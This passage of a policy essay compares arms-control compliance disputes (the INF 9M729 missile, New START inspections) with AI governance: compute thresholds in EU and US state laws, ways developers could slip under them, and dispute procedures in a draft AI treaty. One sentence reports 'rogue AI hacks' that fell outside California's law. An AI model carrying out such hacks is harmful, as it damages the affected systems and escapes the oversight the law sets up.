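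According to American intelligence, Russia exploited this rule. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 briefing to reporters, Coats said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a naval missile. Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, he said, which was legal for a short-range one. Neither kind of test looked like a breach by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

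The accusation depended on the two missiles being the same, which Russia denied. Russia also said that the 9M729 had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. That could not settle the matter, because a cruise missile could break the treaty without ever making a long flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests, but a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel. That distance varies with altitude and route, so analysts also need to estimate the missile's weight and how much fuel it holds.

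The United States knew of the tests in 2008 but did not raise them with Russia until May 2013. Gottemoeller told Congress that analysts initially had no reason to rule out a permitted naval or air-launched missile. Two senators asked whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks officials may simply have needed data from more flights, which is plausible because the case depended on comparing two series of tests.

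### Secret evidence

When the United States made the accusation public in July 2014, it did not name the missile or describe the tests. Officials wanted to protect their sources, and Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the Americans had detected the violation.

US officials released details slowly. By 2017 the United States said it had given Russia the designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Christopher Ford, a White House official, first named the missile publicly on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. US officials publicly explained the two kinds of test a year later, after President Donald Trump had announced that he would leave the treaty.

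Podvig and Woolf are virtually certain that Russia could identify the missile all along. But they think the piecemeal disclosures made the dispute harder to resolve, because Russia could say it did not know what it was supposed to correct. American officials saw Russia's response only as evasion. One who left the State Department in 2016 recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) raising the missile more than 20 times without the Russians ever acknowledging that it existed.

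Russia acknowledged the missile once Washington had published its name, so earlier disclosure might have narrowed the dispute. It probably would not have ended it, because Russia immediately began arguing instead that the missile's range was legal and, according to Coats, refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

A government with secret evidence can disclose it and perhaps lose the source, or withhold it and ask others to trust its conclusion. The United States showed its evidence to some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion. This kept the alliance together but gave Russia and neutral countries nothing to examine. Inspections largely avoid the problem, because the inspected state already knows how the inspectors got their measurements. But the INF inspections had ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed their last declared missiles.

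An intelligence agency that learned of a forbidden AI training run from an informant inside the laboratory would face the same choice. The agency could speak much more freely about records from monitoring equipment that both governments had agreed to install.

### The late commission and the end of the treaty

Either party could call a meeting of the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission to "resolve questions relating to compliance". The United States did so in October 2016, more than three years after it first raised concerns about the Russian missile. The two sides met that November, exchanged complaints and made no progress. Russia reportedly began deploying the missile that December. A second meeting, in December 2017, ended with both governments saying the treaty was still important.

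The United States and Russia discussed the dispute at length outside the INF Treaty's commission. When the United States left the treaty, the White House counted more than 30 meetings over nearly six years. But Podvig and Woolf argue that keeping the case out of the commission for so long hindered constructive discussion. They add that the Obama administration apparently would not discuss a remedy until Russia admitted a violation, even an inadvertent one. The Standing Consultative Commission had not required such an admission before the two sides could work on a dispute.

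Russia's most serious counter-charge was about the MK-41, a launcher that American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had installed MK-41s on land in Romania for missile defence, and Russia said they could also hold cruise missiles. The United States denied any violation. Both governments were worried about equipment that was legal at sea but might be illegal on land.

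According to press reports, Russia proposed a trade in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia would display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range, and the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire missiles of that range. The Americans refused. Andrea Thompson, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not show how far it could fly.

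Thompson had a point, since a missile can be flown short of its full range in a demonstration, and a parked missile reveals little about its fuel. Specialists would have learned much more by opening the missile and measuring its tank and weight, but Russia reportedly offered only a display and a demonstration. The American position had also hardened by January, when the United States would accept only destruction. In December, Thompson had said that Russia could scrap the missile or its launcher, or verifiably modify the system to shorten its range, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018).

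Russia then showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, permitted missile because its warhead and guidance system were larger.

When Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he cited both Russia's violation and China, which had never joined the treaty and was building missiles of the range it banned. The United States and Russia both suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it ended on 2 August.

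### New START and the converted launchers

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which shared its name with the nuclear-testing commission of 1990, had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. By February 2023 the parties had made 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 commission meetings, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

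The commission's longest-running substantive dispute was about conversion. A party could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52H bombers. Russia complained, including in a letter to the US Congress, that it could not verify that the conversions were irreversible. FAS notes that the treaty did not require them to be, and that the United States insisted it had followed the agreed procedures.

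Russia cared about the converted launchers and bombers because counting them would have put the United States over the treaty's limit. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum, without counting the converted ones. Official American data list 41 converted B-52Hs, which alone would have raised the total to about 841. The American position fits the treaty text better, but Russia had reason to worry about what would happen once the treaty ended. According to *Гатилов* (Мамров, 2026), a report on a Russian state news site, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July 2026 that Washington had confirmed it was ready to re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons. If he described the American position correctly, the conversions were reversible, though still not a breach.

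### The meeting that did not take place

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it announced an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its sites under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions. It argued that Western visa and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could come, and that the clause covered particular problems at particular sites, not a whole country.

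A commission might have settled this question by agreeing on a list of flight routes and a promise of visas. The parties arranged a session in Cairo for late November, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that they expected to discuss inspections and perhaps resolve the problem. Russia called the session off days beforehand, blaming the "extremely negative situation" in relations with the United States, and refused to set a new date.

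In January 2023 the U.S. State Department found Russia in breach of New START for refusing inspections and for not holding the commission session within 45 days of the date originally proposed. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. His foreign ministry said that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, and that this was a fundamental change in the circumstances under which the two countries had signed the treaty. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty's numerical limits, but promised that Russia would observe them until the treaty expired.

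The United States called the suspension legally invalid and proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia promptly rejected. According to the U.S. State Department, the United States then retaliated in stages. From March it withheld its twice-yearly data, though it published the totals in May. In June it stopped sending most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld measurements from missile tests.

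The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows the effect of losing the inspections. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, so loading one more missile could have put it over. Under the treaty, inspectors at a missile base received a list of the warheads on every deployed missile there, chose one missile and counted its warheads themselves. American satellites and other national technical means could not replace that information. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to keep the limits but declined to discuss the department's doubt.

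### After New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used the single five-year extension it allowed. According to Averre's *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026), Putin had offered to keep observing the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump declined, saying, "We'll just do a better agreement," and wanted China included. A few days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In early August, as those six months were ending, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives.

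On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on limits had begun by December, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits soon. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

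### What the two commissions lacked

| Condition | 9M729 under the INF Treaty | New START after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed facts | No agreement on whether the two series of tests used the same missile | Neither side denied that inspections and meetings had stopped; warhead numbers became uncertain afterwards |
| Inspection rights | Expired in 2001 | In force until 2026, but unused after March 2020 |
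| Clear definitions | A cruise missile's range depended on estimates | Clear limits; arguments over exemptions and conversions |
| Will to keep the treaty | Both governments professed it but had reasons to leave | Russia put its quarrel over Ukraine first; the United States later declined to prolong the limits |

New START had most of what the INF Treaty lacked, including precise numbers and a right to inspect, but its commission still failed. Political will therefore seems to matter most, as Podvig and Woolf also conclude. Inferring a lack of will from the failure itself would be circular, so the better evidence is what the governments gave up. The Soviet Union dismantled a very expensive radar at Krasnoyarsk to get START, and the United States tolerated the RS-24 in 2007. Neither side made a comparable concession in Geneva in 2019.

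The other conditions still affected how much damage the dispute did. Years of New START data gave American analysts a recent baseline, so they could limit their doubts to a small number of warheads. In the INF case, they had gone more than a decade without inspections, and the two governments could not agree even on what had been flight-tested.

### Does compliance need management or enforcement?

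Scholars disagree about why states break treaties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, states' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and the time that large changes take. They considered punishment burdensome and mostly irrelevant to these causes. Instead, they thought parties should share information, clarify the rules, help states that fall behind and press them to explain themselves. Delays in destroying chemical weapons fit this theory well.

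George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high because treaties ask for little. They called a treaty "deep" if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In a simplified form, cheating pays if

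gain from cheating > chance of detection × cost of the response

If the gain from cheating is worth 10 and the chance of detection is one half, the cheater's loss from the response must exceed 20. Talking may raise the chance of detection, but on this view it cannot replace the response.

The 9M729 case supports Downs and his colleagues if the American account is right. On that account, Russia split its tests between two launchers to hide the missile's range, which suggests a deliberate violation rather than a misunderstanding of the rule. The treaty was also deep, since it had eliminated more than 2,600 missiles and American intelligence believed that Russia now wanted such weapons again. The expected response was weak. The United States announced research on a missile of its own, along with economic measures, only in December 2017, a year after the reported deployment. Early that year Trump's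 defence secretary, James Mattis, had said that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

The United States eventually punished Russia by withdrawing from the treaty, but that did not work either. Withdrawal released Russia from a ban it apparently no longer wanted, and NATO said it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Enforcement requires a penalty that the violator dislikes more than the end of the treaty, and the United States did not find one. Defenders of Chayes and Chayes can also object that the dispute did not fairly test their method, since the inspections had lapsed, the commission was idle until 2016 and the United States withheld the central evidence.

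New START is harder for the management theory to explain, because its machinery had worked for years. The conversion dispute arose from a genuine ambiguity of the kind that Chayes and Chayes describe, but the suspension did not. Russia understood that it had to attend the commission and openly refused, for reasons unrelated to missile launchers, so a better definition would not have brought its delegates to Cairo. The United States retaliated by withholding data and visas, but that did not bring them back either. The loss mattered little to Russia compared with what was at stake in Ukraine.

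Yet Russia seems to have kept roughly to the warhead limit for three years without inspections. Downs and his colleagues could explain this by saying that the limit was shallow, since Russia may not have wanted many more warheads. They could add that the United States could have responded to a build-up by deploying more warheads of its own. Chayes and Chayes could say that Russia still preferred to keep its main promise despite its grievance. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

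Two failed cases are also a biased sample. They favour the enforcement theory because they leave out the thousands of notifications and hundreds of inspections that caused no crisis. For routine questions, the record supports Chayes and Chayes. But a commission that works only by consent cannot even make a government attend once that government has decided that it wants the forbidden weapon or that a larger quarrel matters more than the treaty.

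## 2023–2026: fixed compute limits or case-by-case rulings for AI

A commission would have less to settle if an agreement's rules left little room for argument. Governments have tried to write such rules for AI since October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union and several American states have passed laws with bright-line rules based on numerical thresholds. None of these laws forbids a training run. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties, such as publishing its safety plans, so a mistaken classification does less harm than it would under a treaty that banned the run.

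### What the enacted rules count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold that it considers equally capable.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes compute used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore cannot count fine-tuning its own model as a separate, small run.

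New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, initially went further by also covering models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

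New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the distillation clause and a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's almost word for word. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

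| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by another firm | Can make that firm a provider | Unclear | Unclear |
| Compute used to train a teacher model | Not clearly covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The legislature, after yearly advice | The legislature, after yearly advice from 2028 |

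The "unclear" entries arise when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The model is above the limit, but both state laws define a frontier developer as someone who "has used" that much computing power, and the firm itself used far less. The firm is probably exempt, though a lawyer could argue that the count includes the original run.

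### The one-third rule in numbers

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

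If the firm does not know and cannot estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The table applies the rule to a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so one third is 10^25.

| Modification | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 9 × 10^24 | 30% | No presumption |
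| One run of 1.1 × 10^25 | 37% | Presumed to be a new model |
| One run of 4 × 10^24, by a firm that cannot estimate the original figure | 13% | Presumed to be a new model, because the substitute limit is 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Four runs of 9 × 10^24 each | 120% in total | Depends on whether the runs count together |

In the third row, the Commission sensibly uses a low number when a firm doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, so the firm gains nothing from not knowing.

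The fourth row shows a weakness in the limit. The firm has far exceeded it if the four runs count as one modification, but never reaches it if each run counts separately. Different firms could also take turns. If each of four firms added 30% to the total it inherited, the final model would have 1.3^4, or almost 2.9, times the original compute, and no firm would have crossed one third. The outcome depends on the baseline, as it did when Russia compared its RS-24 missile with the older Topol.

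The rule also misses the kind of modification that has recently mattered most. If another company had given GPT-4o the reasoning training that produced o1, the compute used would have been far below the one-third threshold, judging by Epoch AI's guess.

It is unclear whether the Commission could still call a modification below the one-third threshold a significant change. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes one third as an "indicative criterion", which would allow exceptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* reads more like a fixed rule, because it says firms become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. A small company would prefer the fixed rule, since it could then fine-tune below the threshold without asking anyone.

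### Teachers and tools

Distillation is easier to hide from these counts. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 trillion tokens. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this uses 3 × 10^26 operations. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of examples at about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 10^24. Finally, the company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a student model from scratch.

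The student's own training compute is below every limit in the table. The EU also counts the compute for generating synthetic data, but that raises the total only to 6 × 10^24, still below 10^25. If the law counted the teacher's training as well, the total would exceed 3 × 10^26.

New York's original clause would probably have covered this student. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed, the student's training would cost about $7 million, above the clause's $5 million floor. But as computing got cheaper, larger and larger runs would have fallen below that floor. Officials would also have had to decide whether a student's capabilities were "similar" to its teacher's. A student as large as its teacher might not have been covered, because the definition required a smaller model.

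Scaffolding involves no training, so it doesn't count toward any of these totals. It might still matter for models already covered in California and New York, where a developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version". The developer's own safety framework describes how it decides when a modification is large enough. A company and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether new tools qualify, with the company arguing that the model is unchanged and the critics arguing that the product can now do much more.

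### How a fixed number ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers learn to do more with the same compute. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because each generation used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

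If the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Capability at a fixed level of compute would rise by about 0.3 units a year. The best models, which also used more compute each year, improved by about 0.55 units a year. A cap that froze training compute might let more than half of recent progress continue, though it could also slow the experiments that produce better algorithms.

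The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave yearly factors of five, four and 20, and the full range ran from one (no ageing) to 50. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the teacher's compute would have confused the comparison. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast a limit ages when developers can copy from a stronger model.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP supports the same conclusion. According to backslashN, the total included reinforcement learning, so California's rule on later training would not bring those models above the limit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that some of them had advanced the frontier and that a limit of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports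 that Anthropic had supported SB 53's limit as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

McCandlish expected the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes the recommendation more credible. With a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, roughly the time since California passed its law. The new threshold would therefore soon need another cut.

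McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 limit had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered its narrow scope a mistake. The compute limit may not have been the only obstacle, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A hack that hurt nobody might not qualify even if the law covered the model.

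A fixed compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise such thresholds over time, while Anthropic wants to lower one such threshold. These positions conflict only if the thresholds have the same purpose. A law meant to track the few most advanced models may need a higher threshold as companies buy more chips, whereas a treaty meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability needs a lower one as algorithms improve.

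### The case for each approach

A fixed limit lets a developer know its position before it spends any money. It also gives officials a quick answer and makes it harder for them to favour an ally or a national company. California's legislature wrote these advantages into SB 53's review process. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria for revising definitions, which include whether developers can apply them before training, how simple they are, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test does badly on the first criterion because developers cannot test a model before training it.

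A developer that knows the compute limit is 10^26 operations can avoid it by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 or moving work into distillation. Case-by-case rulings handle this better because officials can judge a model by what it is able to do, however its developer divided up the training. Similarly, the ban on chemical weapons is based on purpose, so it covered the nerve agent used against Navalny even though that agent was not listed.

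Discretion causes more problems between governments than within one. If a company disputes a finding by the Commission, it can go to court. The United States and China have no common regulator or court that could decide such a case against either of them, so each would judge its rival's models while defending its own. They might agree to let each other's doubtful models pass. A ruling could also come too late to be useful. The Standing Consultative Commission took almost four years to close the case of the Soviet control silos, whereas AI companies replace their models within months.

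### Do numerical caps prevent disputes?

Governments can agree on a numerical cap and still dispute how to measure compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then argued for years about how to measure a test's yield. Supporters of numerical caps can argue that a number leaves governments nothing to interpret, but the dispute over yields suggests otherwise.

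Training compute raises the same problem. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines gives two ways to estimate it. The architecture-based approach uses the model's design and the amount of training data. A 200-billion-parameter model trained on eight trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they actually achieve. If the developer used 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second for 30 days, and they achieved 37% of that speed, the estimate is again about 9.6 × 10^24. An outsider who assumed 40% would get 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

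The parties would also have to define what counts as an operation. Many chips perform 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and a user replying to backslashN puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. California and New York count every integer or floating-point operation equally. Two developers could therefore use the same kind and number of chips for a month, at different precisions, and report totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

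Even careful outsiders can be badly wrong. The same user had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, the user halved the hardware estimate, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Under a treaty cap of 10^26, a rival government relying on the first estimate might have wrongly alleged a breach.

A compute cap can narrow disputes, though it does not prevent them. Specialists can inspect logs, agree on a utilisation rate and recalculate a total, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is too dangerous. Numerical limits worked best in arms control when both sides could see what they were counting and had agreed how to count it. For example, nobody disputed that Russia and the United States had missed the 2012 deadline for destroying chemical weapons. A compute cap would come closer to that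 level of agreement if its text defined an operation, stated which runs to add together, and gave inspectors access to the records.

### Combining numbers with judgement

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and closer examination, including tests of what it can do, and the results would guide any restrictions. Regulators would update the threshold and add other measures. But the closer examination would apply only to models above the threshold, so a model distilled from another would still avoid it if its own training compute was below the threshold.

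The EU's presumption goes further because it allows exceptions in both directions. The compute threshold applies unless someone objects, but a developer can argue that a model above it is harmless, and the Commission can also cover a dangerous model below it. An international agreement could copy this by combining a compute cap with a purpose clause, such as a ban on splitting or relocating training to evade the cap. The clause would cover the four runs in the earlier example if they were parts of one plan. It would also require someone to judge intent, so the drafters should limit it to conduct that the parties can describe in advance.

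A safe harbour protects developers from the uncertainty that such a clause creates by guaranteeing that anyone who meets stated conditions counts as compliant. SB 53 contains a small one. If California designates a federal incident-reporting rule as good enough, a developer who follows that rule counts as complying with the state's. An AI agreement could treat very small training runs as compliant whatever their purpose, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP. The boundary of a safe harbour also becomes outdated, and a generous boundary would eventually protect the models that the agreement was meant to stop.

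Scheduled revision directly addresses the ageing of fixed limits. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, so the legislature must now act to make each change. With a sixfold yearly gain, even a prompt annual update would leave the limit six times too high just before each change.

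A treaty would face a harder version of this problem, because a government that benefited from an outdated cap could refuse to revise it. The drafters could instead have the cap fall automatically unless the parties agreed to stop it. The cap would have to halve about every five months to offset a sixfold yearly gain. That rate is so uncertain that a fixed schedule might soon be far too strict or too loose. A falling cap also becomes harder to verify. At 10^23 FLOP, a thousand H100s could finish a forbidden run in about three days, and satellites might not detect the building.

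Pachocki has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, with each limit tied to progress in safety instead of a date. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Whether a developer could pass the numerical limit would therefore depend on a judgement about safety. Companies would adopt the limits individually. Governments using the same approach would have to agree on who decides whether a rival's laboratory has reached the milestone.

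## 2025–2026: dispute procedures in draft AI treaties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out in detail who decides disputes. Its four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do so safely, which they think could take decades. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits AI training and research. MIRI released the draft in November 2025 and an article-by-article explanation, the *Summary*, in May 2026.

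The drafters concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and they call many of their numbers guesses. But they specify who would rule on a doubtful case, which some other work on AI agreements leaves out. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to detect violations but excludes collective decision-making and enforcement.

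### The limits

| Kind of training | Compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any run | Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 | Forbidden |
| Any other run | Above 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any run | Up to 10^22 | Free |

The definitions would prevent some of the arguments described earlier. If a laboratory used 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an old model that had taken 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only the new computation would count, so the run would be legal. The draft uses this rule because the weights of many powerful older models are already public. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they could stop large modifications. The draft also counts operations either at face value or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer could not lower its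 count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

The definitions also do not state whether to add together the compute from successive runs on the same model. Twelve rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would total 1.08 × 10^23, above the post-training limit, yet each round would be too small to need approval. One government could call this a single run split up to evade the rule, and the other could call it twelve legal runs. The definition of a training run covers only the process that adjusts a model's own weights, so the compute used to train a teacher model apparently does not count towards its student's total.

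Small groups of chips make such cases harder to detect. The draft requires governments to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities, but people could keep smaller ones elsewhere. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, they would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks.

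### Approval before a run begins

A developer planning a training run that needs approval would have to report its code, training data and estimated compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, which a new Coalition Technical Body would maintain. That body could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

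When a run needs prior approval, a deadlock no longer benefits the side that wants to proceed. Russia could keep developing its RS-24 missile while the Americans asked questions in the START commission, but under this draft a run could not start until both inspectors were satisfied. Similarly, if the technical body could not be sure what monitored chips were being used for, their owner would have to switch them off.

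The disadvantage is that an inspector could hold up a rival's harmless project, and the rival could do the same in return. The draft sets no deadline for inspectors to answer. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treated 30 days of silence as approval, though the agency in charge could extend the period as often as it liked.

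### Who interprets the research limits

A compute cap would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research. The restriction covers improvements in training methods that would "significantly" increase a general-purpose model's capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed to develop such systems. The earlier version covered any improvement in capability or efficiency. The narrower rule would restrict fewer researchers, but officials would have to judge which improvements are significant.

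The technical body's Research Controls division, which would include a representative of every member state, would classify restricted research as either banned research or controlled research, which governments must monitor. It would also answer questions from researchers, companies and governments about where the boundaries lie. A laboratory could therefore ask before starting a project, an option that none of the arms control commissions offered to private companies.

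Research on scaffolding would be an early test of the dispute procedure. The draft's list of restricted research mentions training methods, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a model's weights. But in their commentary, the drafters call for a ban that also covers better algorithms for running models. A government could cite the text to defend scaffolding research, and a rival could cite the treaty's purpose to object. The technical body would at least be monitoring the subject, because the drafters expect it to watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable.

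The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted cluster size or the research boundaries if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last 30 days and then need approval from the Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China.

This is a sensible response to the speed of AI research. Suppose a new technique let a model trained with 10^23 FLOP match one trained with 10^25. The Director-General could lower the limits at once, without waiting for a conference. But a government that expected to gain from the technique could withhold its approval, and the old limits would return after 30 days. Each council member could also veto the technical body's decisions, though it is unclear from the wording whether a member could do so during those 30 days.

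### The dispute clause

Any member state could raise a concern about another, even about a situation that is only "ambiguous", by sending it to the other government, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other government would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the situation within five days. Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the chemical weapons ban but halved its ten-day limit because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

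If the answer did not resolve the matter, the complaining state could ask the Executive Council to help. The council could have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

The clause sets deadlines for the accused government but none for the council. The government could answer on the fifth day, and the two council members could then discuss the answer for months. Even five days could be too long when the dispute is about a secret facility, because 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day on the drafters' assumptions, which include fast 8-bit arithmetic.

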